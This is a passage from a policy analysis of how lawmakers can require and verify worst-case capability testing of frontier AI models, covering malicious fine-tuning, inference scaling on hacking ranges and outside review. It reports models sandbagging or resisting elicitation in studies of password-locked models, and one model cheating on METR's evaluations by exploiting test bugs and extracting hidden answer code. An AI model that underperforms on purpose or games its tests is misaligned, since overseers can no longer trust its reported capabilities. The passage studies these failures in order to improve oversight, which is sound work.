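The cybersecurity training achieved much less. On the professional capture-the-flag challenges, the fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. The model card puts the fine-tuned model 3 percentage points below o3. On five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must chain several steps, every model scored 0% before and after the fine-tuning when it had no help. Wallace and colleagues report some successes when the models received hints, but the model card says that no model solved any scenario even with hints.

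Wallace and colleagues explain why the methods that worked in biology did so little in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals could not improve its performance. Browsing helped it make progress in only 4% of cases. Most failures had little to do with hacking. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools, or gave up on promising approaches. It had already had extensive training in working on its own, and more practice on security puzzles didn't fix those weaknesses. METR's experiment with GPT-4 had similar results.

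They also tried having the model imitate another model's successful solutions, and a scaffold in which the model chose the best of several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four points.

Repeated attempts are a different matter. OpenAI counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, so the number of attempts is part of the score. To estimate what more attempts would bring, Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve:

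share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^a)

Here k is the number of attempts, p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and a allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. If p is 5% and a is 1, meaning the attempts are independent, twelve attempts would solve 46% of the challenges. If a is 0.5, they would solve only 16%. Wallace and colleagues estimated from the fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

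Whether an attacker can make 367 attempts depends on the target. Someone searching published software for weaknesses on a private machine can fail hundreds of times without consequences, but someone attacking a live system would probably be noticed long before the 367th attempt. A law could therefore allow many attempts in tests of the first kind of attack and few in tests of the second. A single limit for both would either understate what a patient attacker can do or count attacks as successes that would fail in practice.

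### Stopping, and what one result covers

The developer also has to know when it has done enough elicitation. A rule could set a fixed budget, but that would encourage the developer to spend the money badly. Wallace and colleagues instead decided when to stop training by testing the model on a separate set of public cybersecurity challenges. This guards against overfitting, in which a model keeps improving at the tasks it trains on but gets no better, or even gets worse, at new ones.

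A legal rule could combine the two. The developer would continue until E reached R, the budget ran out, or a substantial final share of the spending, say a third, had brought no gain larger than the test's margin of error. It would have to report the best version it found. Stopping when E reaches R makes sense because the duties already apply then, and further training would only produce a more dangerous model.

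The rule must also specify which ways of modifying a model count. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats tests with adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before releasing a model's weights. It also calls for the analysis of safeguards to cover other methods, such as merging the model with another or steering its internal activity. The *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) extends the approach to models trained on biological data, and assumes an adversary who can fine-tune them on public datasets or examine their internal representations. The list of methods will grow, so a law would do better to set the budget and leave the list to guidance that a regulator can update quickly.

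One worst-case test can sometimes serve for several models. OpenAI did not repeat its test when it later published gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of fine-tuned versions for classifying content. It reasoned that the earlier estimate still applied because the new versions had received no additional biological or cybersecurity data. This reasoning is sound if the simulated adversary could have done the new training within its budget. It would fail for a derivative that had received much more training, because an attacker who started from that derivative would get the training without using any of the budget. The law could allow a developer to reuse a result until total spending on modifications since the test passes a set share of B.

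### The hazard of building the test model

A successful worst-case elicitation test produces what the law is meant to prevent. If E reaches R, the developer has a dangerous model with no refusals, stored as a file that someone could copy. The training data may also be hazardous because it collects specialist knowledge in one place, and a published account of the method may be hazardous too.

To limit the risk of misuse, OpenAI kept the fine-tuned models inside the company and described the training only in general terms. Wallace and colleagues argue that, with so little detail, the benefits of openness about the process outweigh the help it might give attackers. Most of their biology tests also asked about harmless, ordinary laboratory work that draws on the same skills as building a weapon. This makes the tests less risky but weakens the evidence, because nobody knows exactly how well a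 score on ordinary troubleshooting predicts a model's ability to help with a weapon.

SB 1047 shows what security duties could look like in law. Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model and the derivatives under its control against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated and well-resourced attackers. Those derivatives would have included a maliciously fine-tuned test model, if the bill is read as its drafters probably intended. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a theft. The bill would also have prohibited using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but it exempted use solely for training or reasonable evaluation, so it would not have prevented the test.

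The danger the test adds depends on what attackers could do without the test model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker with the assumed budget can make a similar version, so stealing the test model saves some millions of dollars and some months of work. With a closed model, most attackers can't fine-tune the weights, so a stolen test model would give them something they couldn't otherwise get. But if the developer protects the test model and the original equally, a thief who could steal one could probably steal the other, and the added risk comes mainly from the extra copies and the additional people who handle them.

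OpenAI's voluntary test was a favourable case, because the company could choose what to build and already had valuable models to protect. A mandate would also reach developers with weaker security and require them to make the most dangerous version of their model that the budget allowed. The law should require secure storage before the test starts, limit access to the people who need it, and require deletion once any review is complete. A developer that can't meet those conditions could skip the test and accept the duties that would apply if its model had reached the red line.

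## Can worst-case elicitation find a model's ceiling?

A developer that meets all these requirements still learns only what its own team managed to get out of the model. One genuine break-in to the test network shows that the model can do it, even if later attempts fail. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model can't, because somebody with a better prompt or more patience might have succeeded.

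The elicited score E is therefore only a lower bound on the present ceiling C, as long as the testers stay within the adversary's means. Trying another method can raise E or leave it unchanged, but it can't show that no better method exists. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about prompts. It defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, so proving the capability is absent requires ruling out every such prompt.

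Repeated failures can be used to estimate an upper limit on a method's success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, and sixty with a rate of up to 5%. But sixty failures with a bad scaffold are very little evidence of how the model would perform with a good one.

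So a regulator can't expect proof that a model is below the red line, and has to estimate how close E is to C. That estimate would be more trustworthy if the score stopped rising as testers put in more effort, if separate teams got similar results, and if the same methods had recovered capabilities that experimenters hid on purpose.

### Do scores level off?

Computation per attempt is the easiest kind of effort to measure. Testers count it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and usually stop an attempt after a fixed number. This limit used to do little harm in hacking tests. According to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which Britain's AISI published in March 2026, many older models couldn't stay on task for long, so a higher limit mostly raised the cost of a test without improving the results.

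Newer models make better use of the extra tokens. AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt on part of its private test suite, and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, raised its limit to 1,000 turns. Both found that models from November 2025 could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

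A score that behaves like this has no obvious ceiling short of 100%, but raising it takes more money. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the token limit doubles. If the trend held, the same model would reach 50% with about 650 million tokens per attempt. AISI's runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 each on average, so at the same price per token the larger attempt would cost about $130. An adversary with a seven-figure budget could afford thousands of these attempts.

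In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where more inference compute stops improving scores. They gave models unusually large token budgets on seven benchmarks, condensed the earlier history when it grew too long, and allowed repeated answers. On 71 hacking tasks, all ten models they tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

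The threshold for "still improving" is low, though. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as rising if, over its last doubling of tokens, it gained at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. With five runs on each of 71 tasks, two additional successes among the 355 runs during that doubling are enough. Some of the ten curves may therefore be nearly flat, and the tasks solved only with at least 10 million tokens are better evidence that large budgets matter.

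Outside hacking, the results vary widely. The gains below are averages over six models, in points on each benchmark's 0-to-100 scale.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
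| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On HealthBench, using 600 times as many tokens added almost nothing to the score. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the share of conversations above a pass mark rose from 50% to 78%. Someone still has to recognise the best answer, which a novice might not be able to do. On FrontierMath, by contrast, three of the newer models did worse when the budget was split. A score can stay flat when testers add one kind of effort and rise when they add another, so a developer that has tried only longer attempts hasn't shown a plateau that should matter to a regulator.

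Fixed token budgets also hide more capability in stronger models. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, measures this effect using a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthened the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. A buffer that covers the effect of a tight limit on today's models may be too small for next year's, even if the test stays the same.

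Sometimes the score levels off because the test has no harder questions. AISI reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its suite, even with only 2.5 million tokens. The longest task would take a human 12 hours, so the suite could not measure how the models would do on a 20-hour task.

AISI then built harder tests, including Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every run they completed, with their safeguards disabled, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2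 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The limit of 50 million tokens, which was generous in March, would have cut off at least half of that model's runs.

More computation doesn't improve performance on some tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares an offensive security benchmark, where success rises with computation, with a defensive one, where more computation brought no meaningful improvement. Lawmakers can't assume that scores always keep rising, and developers can't assume that they have stopped, so someone has to measure how performance changes with computation for each dangerous skill.

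### What agreement between teams is worth

Two teams may get the same result because both reached the model's ceiling or because both left out the same things. The agreement between AISI and Irregular in March was useful because they used different tasks and different limits, but both found that scores were still rising, so it doesn't show that either team reached the ceiling.

Their later results on GPT-6 Astra are harder to compare. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, found that the model could threaten real systems but did not successfully attack any fully hardened targets. In December, AISI found that it could take over a hardened network. The targets were different and AISI had switched some protections off, so the results don't contradict each other. But a regulator that had treated the September result as the model's limit would have had little warning of what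 AISI found.

A better arrangement would give both teams the same tasks and count the overlap. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next, and the same arithmetic works here. If one team gets the model to solve n₁ tasks, the other n₂, and m tasks appear on both lists, then the number of tasks the model could solve is roughly

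N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose one team solves 40 tasks and the other solves 35. If 28 of those tasks are the same, N is 50, and the teams have found 47 between them. If only 20 are the same, N is 70 and they have found 55, so each team's own score is far too low. The formula assumes that the teams work independently. Teams that share habits will overlap more than independent teams would, which makes N too small, so the estimate is again something like a lower bound.

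### Recovering a capability that someone hid

Experimenters can also test elicitation directly by hiding a capability of known size and checking whether testers recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues did this with password-locked models, training a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password on five tasks, including programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

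Fine-tuning worked well with good demonstrations. On tasks with long answers, a single high-quality demonstration was often enough to recover most of the lost performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Restoring performance on one group of problems often restored it on others too. When only poor demonstrations were available but good answers could be recognised, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the skill, provided the demonstrations weren't too poor.

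The exceptions matter more for a regulator. Training on demonstrations that were often wrong left the score below the hidden level, no matter how many demonstrations were used. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden skill exceeds that of the people who write the demonstrations. This is a problem for a law about models that may outperform experts. The experiments are also old, and most used models with about 7 billion parameters. Hofstätter and colleagues studied the same problem with password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game* (2025).

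Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran the exercise as a contest between two teams in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests, and the other had to find out which. After 160 hours of work without retraining the models, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain them, it classified two correctly.

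The outcome was better for a threshold rule than this suggests, because the regulator needs to know how capable a model is but not whether it was holding back. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task fully restored the performance of both withholding models, although Taylor and colleagues found this out for one of them only afterwards, because the testers had run out of time to set up the training.

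Eliciting hidden capability depended on training the models on the task being tested. Demonstrations of other tasks did not reliably help, and training the models not to refuse had no effect on the two that were deliberately underperforming. Removing refusals accounted for most of gpt-oss's largest gain in biology, but tests under a law that required only this step could miss deliberate underperformance entirely.

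These successes may not carry over to a model that nobody locked with a password. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model which sandbags for reasons of its own may be harder to unlock. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) treats success on an easily unlocked test model as evidence of that model's weakness more than of the method's strength. On a more robust kind of locked model, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports only partial recovery from one low-effort technique, writing the start of the model's answer for it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that some models they had trained to withhold performance resisted elicitation by reinforcement learning, including in biosecurity tasks.

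The gpt-oss study mainly used reinforcement learning, so a law should probably require fine-tuning on good demonstrations as well. It should also require developers to test their elicitation methods on models with hidden capabilities before relying on them. A method that fails this test is inadequate, and one that passes may still miss capabilities hidden in other ways.

The hidden-capability experiments also turned up an error in the other direction. Let H be a locked model's score with its password. The share of the hidden capability that testers recover is then

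(E − S) / (H − S),

which should be 1 if they recover exactly what was hidden. One of Taylor and colleagues' withholding models scored 13 points higher with its password, but fine-tuning on a single demonstration raised its score by about 35, a share of 2.7. Either the password had not released everything the model could do, or the training had taught it something new about the test. Models that were hiding nothing sometimes gained 10 points as well. At noughts and crosses, most of the models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

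### When the score is too high

A model can do well on a test of dangerous biology by memorising answers, which can be hard to distinguish from skill. Holding back some of the questions, as Wallace and colleagues did with their hardest hacking challenges, guards against this. But it doesn't show whether a model that answers questions about laboratory work can help a person do that work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to carry out five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned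 off. Nobody taught the participants laboratory technique, and they had to work out for themselves which materials they needed.

The main measure was completion of three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The models available included o3, which had scored far above the expert figure on OpenAI's written questions about biological threats. Access to a model with high written scores evidently did not make novices competent at virology in one summer.

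The result is weaker evidence of no effect than it looks, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The group with AI models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These figures are consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

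The trial also tested ordinary use rather than the worst case. It measured how much ordinary products, running models from mid-2025, helped novices who had four hours of instruction in using them. Nobody fine-tuned a model for biology or built software to guide the participants, and 40% of those with AI models never uploaded a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. It shows that a written test can overstate how much a model helps a beginner, but not whether the same is true for a skilled attacker with a specially trained model.

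Hacking tests come closer to the real activity, since a model that breaks into a simulated network is carrying out an attack rather than describing one. But they can still be easier than a real attack. The Zero Energy range had automated protection but no human defenders, AISI had to turn off one important Windows security feature, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it reported, but their success on this range may overstate what they would achieve against a company whose staff are watching.

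### What a law can mean by "ceiling"

If "ceiling" means the best performance anyone could ever get from a model, no test can find it, and developers would have to guess to comply with a law requiring them to certify it. A workable legal definition has to be relative to the testing conditions. The ceiling would then be the best score a competent team can reach on named tests, within a stated budget and with the methods available on a stated date.

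A developer can only estimate even this, so the law should treat scores that reach the red line differently from scores that don't. A score at or above the line would be conclusive unless the developer showed that the model had cheated or that the test was faulty. A lower score would support only the finding that this team did not reach the line with these methods and this budget. To rely on that finding, the developer would have to report how the score changed as effort grew and show that its methods could recover hidden capabilities in comparable models.

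AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that a model has stopped solving harder tasks as the budget grows. Where the curve has flattened in this way, and for more than one kind of effort, E is a reasonable stand-in for C. On current hacking tests it often hasn't flattened, and the law then needs an estimate of what the adversary's full budget would buy. If each doubling adds g points and the adversary can afford k times the computation used in the test, then

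projected score = E + g × log₂ k.

If a model scores 60 and gains 3 points with each doubling of computation, its projected score for an adversary with ten times the test's computation is 70. With the red line at 70, the duties would apply even though no test had recorded that score. The projection could be too high or too low, and AISI still considers forecasting expensive runs from cheaper ones an open problem. But stopping the test at a convenient number of tokens is also a forecast, because it assumes that more tokens would not raise the score.

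None of this corrects for tests that exaggerate real-world danger. A developer shouldn't be able to lower E because laboratory novices did badly in a trial, since E measures performance on the tests. Trials like the one by Hong and colleagues are evidence about which test score corresponds to a dangerous level of help, and for whom, so they should inform the choice of R.

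## Which rule can an outsider verify?

Both rules depend on a number that the developer produces. An outsider who wants to rely on that number has three things to check:

- **Procedure:** whether the developer did the testing that the rule demands, on the right version of the model.
- **Measurement:** whether the reported score is right, so that somebody who repeated the test would get about the same result.
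- **Protection:** whether a score below the trigger really means that adversaries can't get the model to the red line.

A developer can follow every required step and still miscount the results, or miss most of what the model can do even when the count is correct.

### How to pass by testing weakly

Under the buffer rule, anyone can check whether the reported score, S, reaches the trigger. If the trigger is 55 and the developer reports 53, the duties don't apply. But S depends on the developer's normal effort, and the developer decides what is normal. If a model scores 58 with a generous token limit and 53 with a tight one, the developer can use the tight limit and avoid the duties without reporting anything false. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, describes how a developer can also get a low score honestly by reporting only the results of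 a model with its safeguards on.

A regulator can prevent most of this by prescribing the test, including the questions, the harness, the token limit, the number of attempts and the use of a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Any outsider with access to that version can then check S by running the same test. But a developer can prepare a model for a test it knows in advance, so the regulator would have to keep some questions secret and replace them from time to time.

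An elicitation rule can't prescribe the work in the same detail, because the testers have to find out what works on a particular model. Their work leaves records, such as computing bills, training logs, datasets, saved versions of the model and transcripts of its attempts. An auditor can use these to confirm, for example, that the developer spent $5 million, removed the refusals and tried four scaffolds. But the auditor can't confirm that nobody could have done better, since E is only a lower bound on the ceiling. A team that spent its budget on methods it expected to fail would leave much the same records as a team that tried honestly and failed.

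Developers have a reason to test weakly under either rule. Let L be what the duties would cost the developer, P the penalty for weak testing, and q the chance that the regulator detects and punishes it. Weak testing pays if

L > q × P.

According to Stelling and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own published framework, but it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If complying would delay a product at a cost of $20 million, one fine would not deter the developer even if it were certain to be caught, although damage to its reputation might.

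The chance of punishment, q, is also likely to be lower under the elicitation rule. If an outside team elicits more from a model than its developer did, the developer can reply that the team was more skilled or luckier, and may well be right. By contrast, if an outsider repeats a prescribed test and gets a clearly higher score, the reported score was wrong. The elicitation rule also requires more of the developer's staff, who have to search hard for a result that could delay their own employer's product.

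### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss is the best-documented case of outsiders checking worst-case elicitation. METR, which described its part in October 2025, made 17 recommendations, including seven about elicitation and six about additional tests. It marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR's table shows eight, and METR considered one more partly addressed, which may explain the difference.

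METR reviewed the method from documents and transcripts, and reports no test runs of its own. OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model on which it had tried the method. It then ran the experiments on gpt-oss in light of the reviewers' advice.

The advice improved the tests. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, which tests the debugging of laboratory protocols. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so this one seemed likely to decide whether a model counted as High. An earlier version of ProtocolQA turned out to overestimate performance, and OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. METR also wanted training data closer to that test, so OpenAI added protocols into which o3 had deliberately introduced errors. Outsiders can evidently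 find faults in a competent developer's work without running the model.

The number of adopted recommendations is only a loose measure. METR asked for plots showing how scores in both biology and cybersecurity change with the amount of compute used to run the model. METR says OpenAI provided them for one evaluation, but still counts the recommendation as implemented.

OpenAI had also limited the reviewers to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. That is reasonable for a company about to release a model, but it rules out advice such as building a new test and validating it in a laboratory. OpenAI didn't ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result for others to build on.

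The one urgent recommendation that OpenAI addressed only partly was to state clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. So nobody outside OpenAI could check whether E was below R, however well E was measured. A buffer would have the same problem, because an outsider who doesn't know R can't work out R − b.

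METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its account. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it did remove one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage compared the thresholds in the published paper with those in an earlier draft, and OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. Readers therefore can't see how OpenAI's text changed on the point where METR was least satisfied.

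So the review is good evidence that OpenAI followed a serious procedure, and some evidence that its measurements were sound. It couldn't establish that another team would have got the same scores, that gpt-oss was performing close to its full capability, or that the model was below a threshold that OpenAI had set before it saw the results. METR suggests that developers should ideally publish their thresholds and not change them for each new model. As a compromise, they could give updated thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them.

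### One set of runs, three scores

An outsider who does run the model still has to decide how to score it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time (its 50% time horizon). The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task didn't allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same simple scaffold.

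| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and its answers are the same in every row. If a law had set its trigger at 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under METR's standard method and failed under either alternative. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

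A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its skill at software. Counting it as a failure can understate that skill, because the model may be able to do the task honestly. Breaking out of a test is also some evidence of skill at hacking. Leaving the attempts out avoids both errors, but in this case it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. The best remedy is usually to close the loophole and rerun the task. A law needs to specify which of these the tester must do, because otherwise a developer can choose after seeing all three scores.

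METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. METR needed the developer's figures even though it had good access, including to a version of the model without guardrails and to the model's raw reasoning. METR adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also required OpenAI's approval before publication.

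Even the format of a question can hide an improvement. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from a virology troubleshooting test. OpenAI asked its models to pick the single correct answer, and both o1 and its successor o3 scored 59%. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later asked them to identify every correct answer, and o1 scored 35% and o3 44%. SecureBio recommended the harder format only after OpenAI had published its report, so this doesn't look like manipulation. But an outsider who checked only OpenAI's arithmetic would have confirmed the equal scores and missed the improvement.

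### What developers disclose about elicitation

Most outsiders have no access to the model and depend on what the developer publishes. Stelling and colleagues graded the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria, some of which concerned elicitation and the role of outsiders. A score of 100% means the written policy meets the criterion to the highest standard.

| What the policy should commit the company to | Scores |
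|---|---|
| Elicitation that demonstrably matches what attackers could do | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, five companies 0% |
| Letting third parties vet or contribute to the test protocols | No company above 25% |
| Letting third parties repeat the tests | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25%, the rest lower |
| Not interfering with third parties' findings | All twelve 0% |

The leading companies explain well how they plan to elicit capabilities, but they promise outsiders much less help in checking that work. Their practice can be better or worse than their policies. METR published criticism of OpenAI even though OpenAI had made no promise to allow it. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results.

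Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the 28 criteria of the STREAM standard. Two analysts usually graded each test separately, all three authors settled the disagreements, and the companies could object before publication. None of the reports gave full details of the elicitation, and none stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. Detail also varied within a single report. OpenAI's at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, but only 8 of the 22 that applied to its long-form questions about biological threats. These were among the most detailed reports then available, so they probably make the industry's reporting look better than it was.

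The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared eight developers' disclosures with the EU Code's requirements on elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported some of their methods, including extra attempts, tools and scaffolding. The institute marked Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba "Not Mentioned", though they may still have done elicitation. In its account of GPT-5, OpenAI mentioned scaffolding, special prompts and versions without refusals, but didn't say which it had used in which test, so an outsider can't repeat the tests from that description.

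Independent research doesn't fill the gap. The September 2026 version of *Frontier Lag* finds that only 21.2% of full-text academic papers on reasoning models report whether reasoning was switched on, and 18.4% of full-text papers give the evaluation date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that developers often mention third-party evaluators only in general terms and disclose little about their methods.

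### What the EU Code gives evaluators

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that covers the most advanced models, deals with many of these weaknesses. Appendix 3.4 requires developers to give evaluators adequate access to the model, which can include its internal activity, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers must also provide relevant information about training data and past results, enough computation to repeat runs, and engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

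Appendix 3.5 requires testing by independent external evaluators as well as by the developer's own team, with two exceptions. The developer can skip external testing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception could matter a good deal, since few organisations have the necessary skills. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days.

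Under the Code, independent evaluators may not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and must be free from its control in reaching their conclusions. The developer may not store or analyse their prompts or the model's answers without their express permission. Their reports go into the file for the regulator, and they control publication as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A nondisclosure agreement like METR's could therefore keep some findings from the public.

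Measure 7.3 sets out what the developer must report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. The report must contain all the relevant results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. It must also explain how the developer ran and scored the tests, how it elicited the model's capabilities, and what access and resources each team of evaluators had.

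Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like, but too few to reliably reveal an occasional fault. If 20% of runs went wrong, for example because the model cheated or the software cut off its answer, there is a 33% chance that none of the five would show it. If 5% went wrong, that chance rises to 77%, and the regulator would need about 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty run. The regulator can ask for more samples, and should do so routinely when a score lies near the trigger.

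Another provision requires the developer to state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model would no longer hold. Reed and colleagues found that all three reports lacked such a statement. If the developer says in advance that a score of 60 or higher would invalidate its case, an outsider who gets 62 doesn't have to argue about how to interpret the result.

Developers who don't sign the Code can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers, including requests for information and for access to models, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. These powers matter more for verification than the reports do, because they could let the regulator test a model directly.

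### Secret methods and public checks

The AI Office is entitled to see the developer's report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer may remove whatever would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Some of this secrecy is necessary, because the training methods are hazardous and developers could train on published questions.

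Most of what an outsider needs to know isn't dangerous to publish. A developer can disclose the red line, the assumed adversary, the budget, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and how the score rose with effort, without explaining how to repeat the training. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers can usually publish one sample question even from a private test, with parts blacked out if necessary. When a developer withholds details for security reasons, they still give it credit if a third party confirms that the developer did what it claims. OpenAI should keep its training recipe secret, but it is harder to justify withholding its threshold for High, because an attacker would learn very little from a pass mark.

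When a document does have to stay secret, a developer can use cryptography to prove later that the text has not changed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting evaluations, mentions publishing a hash of a private plan. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. Before the test, the developer would write down its thresholds and publish only the hash. Afterwards it would show the document to the regulator, who could recompute the hash and confirm that it matched. OpenAI could have used this method to prove to METR that it set its thresholds before it had the results.

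Publishing a hash of a document doesn't show that the thresholds in it are sensible. A developer could also publish hashes of ten documents, each with different thresholds, and later reveal the most convenient one. To prevent this, a regulator would have to keep the register itself and accept only one entry per model.

### Replication by a government institute

A government institute can see hazardous material that the public can't, and it has no product to sell. Britain's AISI already tests leading models with safeguards switched off. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, calls for secure infrastructure that would let third parties audit a model thoroughly without exposing it to theft.

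For a buffer rule, the institute would run the prescribed test again on the same version of the model. Chance will make the two scores differ a little even if everyone is honest. If both teams test a model on separate sets of n questions, and its true success rate is p, the scores will differ by less than

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

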